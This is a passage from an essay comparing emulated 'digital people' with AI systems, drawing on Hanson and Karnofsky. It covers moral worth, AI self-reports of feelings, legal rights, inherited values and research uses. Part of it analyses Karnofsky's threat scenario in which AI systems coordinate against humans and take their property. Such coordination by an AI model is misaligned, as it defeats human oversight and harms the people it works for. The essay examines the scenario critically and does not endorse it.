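If digital people did the work instead of AI systems that felt nothing, their well-being would matter as well as their work. The outcome wouldn't necessarily be better, because a hundred million of them might be miserable.

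AI might turn out to have experiences too, in which case a system with human skills would itself be a digital person. But an emulation's reports of its experiences would be better evidence than a language model's. An emulation who said she was in pain would be saying it for much the same reasons as the person she was copied from. A language model learns to talk from human writing, which is full of people describing pain, and a developer can train it to claim feelings or to deny them, so what it says about itself is a poor guide to whether it has experiences.

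For the same reason, an emulation would probably have a stronger claim to legal rights in practice. The day before her scan, she had a passport, a vote and perhaps a husband who would take her side in court. Officials would have to explain why she had lost her rights, whereas an AI system's advocates would have to explain why it should get rights it has never had. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky says that AI systems may deserve rights, and that it would be nice to find a compromise that let them live alongside people. If AI systems did get rights, they would raise the same problems about copied voters as digital people, possibly sooner, because they could be so numerous from the start.

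### Human values without humans

Emulations would start with human values, which is the clearest advantage Hanson gives them. He writes that their world would be strange but contain "much more of what most of us would count as human value" than one based on language models. Karnofsky fears that AI's goals could be indifferent to beauty or suffering.

Hanson now argues that AI would be our descendant in any case. In the interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he borrows a definition from the theory of evolution: a descendant is something that shares features with you because you caused it to. People pass on features through their genes and, for a million years, have also done so by copying one another's behaviour. AI would be a new way. He thinks evolution has made us suspicious of rivals who live alongside us, even close relatives, but indulgent towards our descendants, even odd ones. In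 his view, people who fear AI treat it as a rival, though it will exist only because we made it. Our own ancestors might be horrified that we abandoned their gods, but we still see ourselves as their heirs.

The comparison makes it easier to accept that our successors may differ from us, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky. Under Hanson's definition, an AI system that inherited our languages and mathematics but didn't care at all about suffering would still count as a descendant. The particular features it inherits are what matter. An emulation inherits nearly all of one person's features, including the bad ones, so a copy of a tyrant would have human values in the same sense as a copy of anyone else.

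Hanson has also added a reason to his 1994 case for integrating digital people into society, and it applies to AI as well. He argues that 95% of a country's people don't take the property of the other 5% because everyone would wonder who was next. If AI systems shared laws, finance and government with people, some AI systems would worry that they would be next after humans, and might leave humans' property alone.

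The premise of that argument doesn't hold in Karnofsky's scenario. He supposes that AI systems coordinate with one another against humans, so there wouldn't be a balance of power even if many companies and governments had their own AI. Systems that share a goal needn't fear that the others will turn on them next. The argument therefore depends on whether software minds would have separate interests. Emulations of a thousand different people, each with her own friends and savings, probably would, but a hundred million copies of one AI system, or of one very devoted person, might not.

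### Experiments that AI can't replace

Digital people would be hardest to replace with AI in the study of human behaviour. Researchers can copy an AI system, give each copy a different experience and compare the results, but they learn about that AI system, not about people. AI could still help by designing better trials with biological volunteers and analysing the data. It might also predict how people would respond to a change, though researchers would then have to test the prediction on people.

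AI could come closer to matching a digital copy if it modelled one person in great detail. If a woman were deciding whether to take up meditation, a program that had read all her messages might predict how she would feel after three years of it. But to be as reliable as her digital copy, it would have to reproduce how her mind changed over those years. The better it did this, the more it would resemble an emulation, and the harder it would be to assume that simulating those years was harmless.

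### If skill and moral worth come apart

In the *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky suggests counting a team of skilled AI systems with no moral value and conscious digital beings with few skills as a "digital person". That seems right for growth, because the AI systems would supply the labour. The team could also settle space, with the AI systems building the computers on which the conscious beings lived. But the team fits his claims about freedom and power less well. A digital person who does valuable work can bargain with the owner of her server, or refuse to work if he mistreats her. Conscious beings with no useful skills would have no labour to withhold, so whether they lived in comfort or misery would depend on the goals of the AI systems, or on the people who controlled them.
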